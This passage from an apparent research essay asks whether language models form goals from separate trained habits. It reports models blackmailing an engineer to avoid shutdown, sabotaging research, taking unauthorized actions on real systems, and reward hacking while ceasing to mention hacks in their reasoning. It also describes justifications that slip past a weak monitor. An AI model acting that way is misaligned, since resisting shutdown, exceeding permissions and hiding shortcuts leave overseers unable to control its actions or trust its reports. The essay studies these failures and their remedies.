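If a model explained all its habits by one goal, its descriptions of different habits should have something in common. Bozoukov and colleagues compared the vectors for risky bets and insecure code and found similarities from −0.27 to 0.19, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The betting vector produced matching answers to the questions about code only 18 to 22 per cent of the time, and the code vector did even worse on the questions about betting. The researchers suggest that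 models may be adopting a separate "self-aware persona" for each context and have no unified self-awareness.

But for this comparison the researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen on each habit, so neither copy had two habits to explain together. Someone who gambles and never locks her door might conclude that she is reckless, while two people who each have one of those habits may describe themselves in unrelated terms. Testing whether models do anything similar would require training the same copy on both habits.

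The word game is the closest to pursuing a goal, since the model has to steer a conversation over several turns towards a word that it must not say. But the training examples demonstrated getting the user to say the word, so the model didn't have to come up with that aim to make sense of other habits.

### Does a narrow habit change a model's character?

Small changes to a model's training data can affect much more than the behaviour they target. Qureshi's introduction to an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans describes models that developed "broadly awful personalities" after such changes. One suggested that a user try stealing cargo from ships. Another added Hitler's cabinet to the guest list for a historical dinner party, and one wrote a story about travelling back in time to kill Einstein in his crib. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

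It is hard to think of a goal that all three answers would serve. A story about killing Einstein doesn't help anyone steal cargo, and putting Hitler's cabinet on a guest list would hinder a model that was secretly pursuing power. But a crude fictional villain might give any of these answers. Evans's team also found something like a dial inside the models that controlled how evil they were. This supports the explanation proposed by Marks and colleagues that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate.

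Experiments on Anthropic's Claude models provide more evidence that conduct can depend on a character. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) changed the name of the AI in one such test, about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. If one goal governed everything the model did, the name should hardly matter. But the model may also have treated a scenario about a differently named AI as a request to write fiction, in which case its own goals would not have affected what it wrote.

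Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail:

1. Safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
2. Habits from other parts of training had spread in a bad direction.
3. Safety training had left a gap, and in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training.

The researchers think a gap in safety training is a more likely cause of the bad behaviour than rewards given during training. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which Claude had no tools, such as a program for sending email, whereas in the tests it acted on its own and used tools. In this unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have read the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in science fiction would. Further *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model's better responses, improved the model's behaviour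 in these tests. If rewards had caused the problem, one would expect more of the same training to have made it worse. However, much of this evidence comes from training aimed at harmlessness, so it is weaker evidence that training in other skills did not contribute to the problem.

One of the simplest improvements was to list tools in the chats used for safety training, even though Claude didn't need them there, and to vary the developer's instructions. Behaviour in the tests then improved noticeably faster. This would be expected if Claude had learned good conduct as a habit tied to chats without tools. On this account, Claude blackmailed people because it lacked that habit when tools were present, not because it had built a goal out of its existing habits.

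### Do a model's reasons follow its habits?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This lets researchers see what happens when an instruction conflicts with a habit, as when Ruth's books forbid the alcohol she has always drunk. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested this with Llama 3 8B, a small model:

1. They used reinforcement learning to teach copies of the model five different habits. One copy learned to comply with harmful requests, such as a request for instructions on robbing a bank. The others learned to recommend a safe option, a risky one, an immediate reward or a larger delayed reward.
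2. Training had ten rounds. In each round the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and training favoured the best over the worst.
3. At different points in training, they gave the model a "constitution", a list of principles that asked for the opposite of its habit, and about 60 new cases to decide.
4. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the written reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully *motivated*, meaning that it worked towards a conclusion already chosen).

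In all five settings, the models followed the constitution less as training went on, and their motivated reasoning increased. A model that had learned to prefer immediate rewards played down a principle about long-term value, writing that it might not need the money in a year. Another generated an argument that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so lead to action against racism. Copies that had learned opposite habits gave reasons for opposite choices, so the reasons depended much more on the training than on the merits of the options.

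In the four settings about choices, the instructions made rationalization more likely by asking the model what it thought the right answer was before it went through the principles. When Howe and Carroll told the models to follow the constitution instead, the models obeyed more often. Motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once. Gemini's ratings seem fairly reliable, since one of the researchers scored 50 examples from one setting and came within a point of Gemini's rating on 46 of them.

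Howe and Carroll believe the models did not need written reasoning to reach these answers. If so, the reasoning resembles an excuse for something a person was going to do anyway. They didn't test this by deleting or rewriting the reasoning to see whether the answers changed. That test would be easy to run on a model but is impossible with a person.

A justification can help a model's decision get past a weak monitor even if it has no effect on the decision itself. Howe and Carroll had an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B check whether each response obeyed the constitution. As training progressed, it became more common for this monitor to spot a violation when given only the answer but approve the same answer when also given the reasoning. Gemini made this mistake in at most 2 of about 60 cases.

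Stronger models reason in this way too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, and one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic blames poor operational security, along with the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models in these tests had a task from the start, so motivated reasoning need not imply a hidden goal. Their only goal may have been to finish the task, and the reasoning may have served to justify the next step as allowed.

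### Can the explanation change while the habit stays?

Google found that one model wrote less about a habit as the habit grew stronger. The habit was *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a flaw in how training scores success, for example by writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for such shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and did not contribute to any product.

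*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions, while words related to hacking became 61 per cent less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run where the scoring could not take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before, so it probably stopped mentioning hacks in the first run because it was penalized for doing so.

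A rough calculation helps to put these figures together. Suppose that the model began with 100 hacks and that the number of hacks grew by the same 26 per cent:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The model still mentioned most of the hacks it used. The number it mentioned would have fallen by only a tenth, while the number it used without mentioning would have quadrupled. Most of the drop in hacking vocabulary must then have come from the model writing less about each hack, or less about hacks that it considered and didn't use.

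Under similar pressure, Bo and Peep's followers hid their doubts. In both cases, an observer who relied on what was said would have concluded that the problem was going away. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. To confirm such a change, researchers have to measure the cheating itself, not how often a model's output mentions it.

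Google's result shows that a model can carry out a hack without writing down a reason for it, but the model could have gone through the same reasoning internally. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Researchers will therefore learn less and less about whether a capable model has a goal from reading its written reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on methods that examine a model's internal activity directly.

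### Do reasons affect what a habit becomes?

Kutasov and colleagues came close to testing whether people or models that do the same thing for different stated reasons later act differently. To stop Claude from misbehaving in the fictional dilemmas, they first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar cases in which the assistant refused to do anything wrong. They then made a new set in which the assistant still refused but usually also discussed its ethics and values. They got these fuller answers by adding instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans, and removed the instructions before training.

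They also tried examples that were less like the tests. In these, a user faces a dilemma, such as whether to get around some form of oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
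|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar cases, with refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, with refusals and ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The assistant refuses in both the second and third rows. Refusals alone removed about a third of the misbehaviour, while refusals with ethical reasoning removed more than four-fifths. The advice used about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of refusals and worked as well, although the assistant in the advice examples never had to resist temptation itself.

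In a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice also behaved better than models trained on cases like the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than later models such as Claude Opus 4.5.

The reasons given in the new examples may not account for all of the improvement. The added instructions also told the assistant to oppose deception and respect established rules, so the new examples differed from the old ones in what they said about honesty as well as in how much they explained. In the last step of producing the advice, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, barely lower than with no further training. The rewriting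 could have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it.

Even if the reasons made the difference, they may have taught the model a broader habit instead of a goal. A model that has learned to stop and consider the ethics of an action will behave better in many situations, even if it has no overall aim. One example from the blackmail test fits this reading. The scenario gave the AI the goal of serving American interests. Before the training, models that chose blackmail often argued that they could not serve those interests if they were shut down. After the training, a model listed five options, judged that blackmail would violate someone's privacy and misuse its position, and accepted the shutdown. A goal does seem to guide the action in the earlier reasoning, but it came from the scenario and not from the model's habits.

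Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on examples of good behaviour reduced misbehaviour further when each example began with an instruction to be ruthless and do whatever it takes. Self-perception theory would predict a similar effect in people, because behaving well under orders to be ruthless is better evidence of good character than behaving well when everyone expects it. A simpler explanation is that a model that would normally obey the instruction must change more to match each example, so it learns more from each one.

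### What happens if the doctrine comes first?

Developers can also teach a model its doctrine before most of its habits. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, written to resemble ordinary pre-training text, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories described the characters' thoughts as well as their actions. Many were about situations as ordinary as a difficult conversation, and none was specifically about blackmail. With a large enough set of documents and stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

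A model might learn to recite such a doctrine without acting on it, as a child might with a catechism. Kutasov and colleagues found that the models that remembered the constitution best also tended to answer open questions in line with it and to blackmail less. This correlation doesn't establish that remembering the constitution led the models to follow it, because some models had read more text than others, and reading more could be expected to improve both recall and behavior.

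Other results suggest that the models had only partly absorbed the doctrine. They answered "what do you think" and "what does Claude think" differently, and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. Reinforcement learning improved the models' recall of the constitution but didn't make their answers to open questions fit it any better. Ruth, similarly, had only partly absorbed her group's doctrine when she first handed out leaflets.

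The benefits of the documents lasted through later training. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on documents about the constitution, and then used reinforcement learning to train all four to be harmless. The three still did better than the fourth at the end. Anthropic's summary of *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) describes a similar result, in which what a model learned from later training depended on whether it had first been taught the content of its specification, a document that sets out how it should behave.

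These experiments are good evidence that an explanation can influence what a model learns from later training. But none of the four versions was given the documents after reinforcement learning, so the experiments don't show whether a doctrine introduced after habits are in place would have as much influence.

Lindsey is less optimistic about shaping a model's character, and writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and often changes Claude's behaviour only in narrow contexts. This description fits the drilled refusals better than it fits the advice. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) seems to contradict Lindsey. In that study, AI agents designed training to correct ten separate faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations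 and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Much of the disagreement may be about what counts as the effects of training carrying over. Chen and colleagues asked whether a model trained to be less deceptive on some tests was also less deceptive on others. Someone trying to shape a model's whole character hopes for broader effects, such as honesty training also making the model careful with other people's property. A model could pass every deception test by learning separate habits with no common aim behind them.

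### Has anyone observed a unifying goal forming late?

None of these experiments found a goal that formed late out of separate habits, and most of them could not have. Howe and Carroll followed their models through ten rounds of training, but each model learned only one new habit, so there were no separate habits for a goal to unify. Kutasov and colleagues followed theirs through reinforcement learning and measured how often they misbehaved, but a model might misbehave rarely because it had good habits, a good character or a good goal.

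A better test would be to teach one model several habits, save a copy at regular intervals, and give each copy unfamiliar cases, such as Priya's payroll program, in which different goals lead to different answers. Suppose every case has three possible answers, one that fits the goal of helping the user, one that fits winning approval and one that fits scoring highly. A model answering at random would choose answers that all fit the same goal in 1 of every 9 sets of three cases, but in only 1 of every 81 sets of five. If early copies gave mixed answers and later ones nearly always chose the answer that would win approval, a general tendency would have formed after the habits.

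A model that always chooses the pleasing answer might still be acting out a character rather than pursuing a goal, since a flatterer would do the same without planning anything. To tell the two apart, the researchers would need cases in which winning approval calls for behaviour that doesn't look like flattery. For example, the model might criticize a user's first draft harshly so that the finished work, and the model's help with it, will earn more praise later. If the model did this without any training in harsh criticism, a goal would be the more likely explanation.

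Steering vectors could then help to establish whether the goal caused these behaviors. If removing a single vector stopped the harsh criticism and changed how the model dealt with Priya, while leaving its skill at both tasks intact, the two behaviors would have a common cause inside the model. Repeating this on the earlier copies would show roughly when that cause began to affect the model's behavior, even if such a goal had never appeared in its written reasoning.
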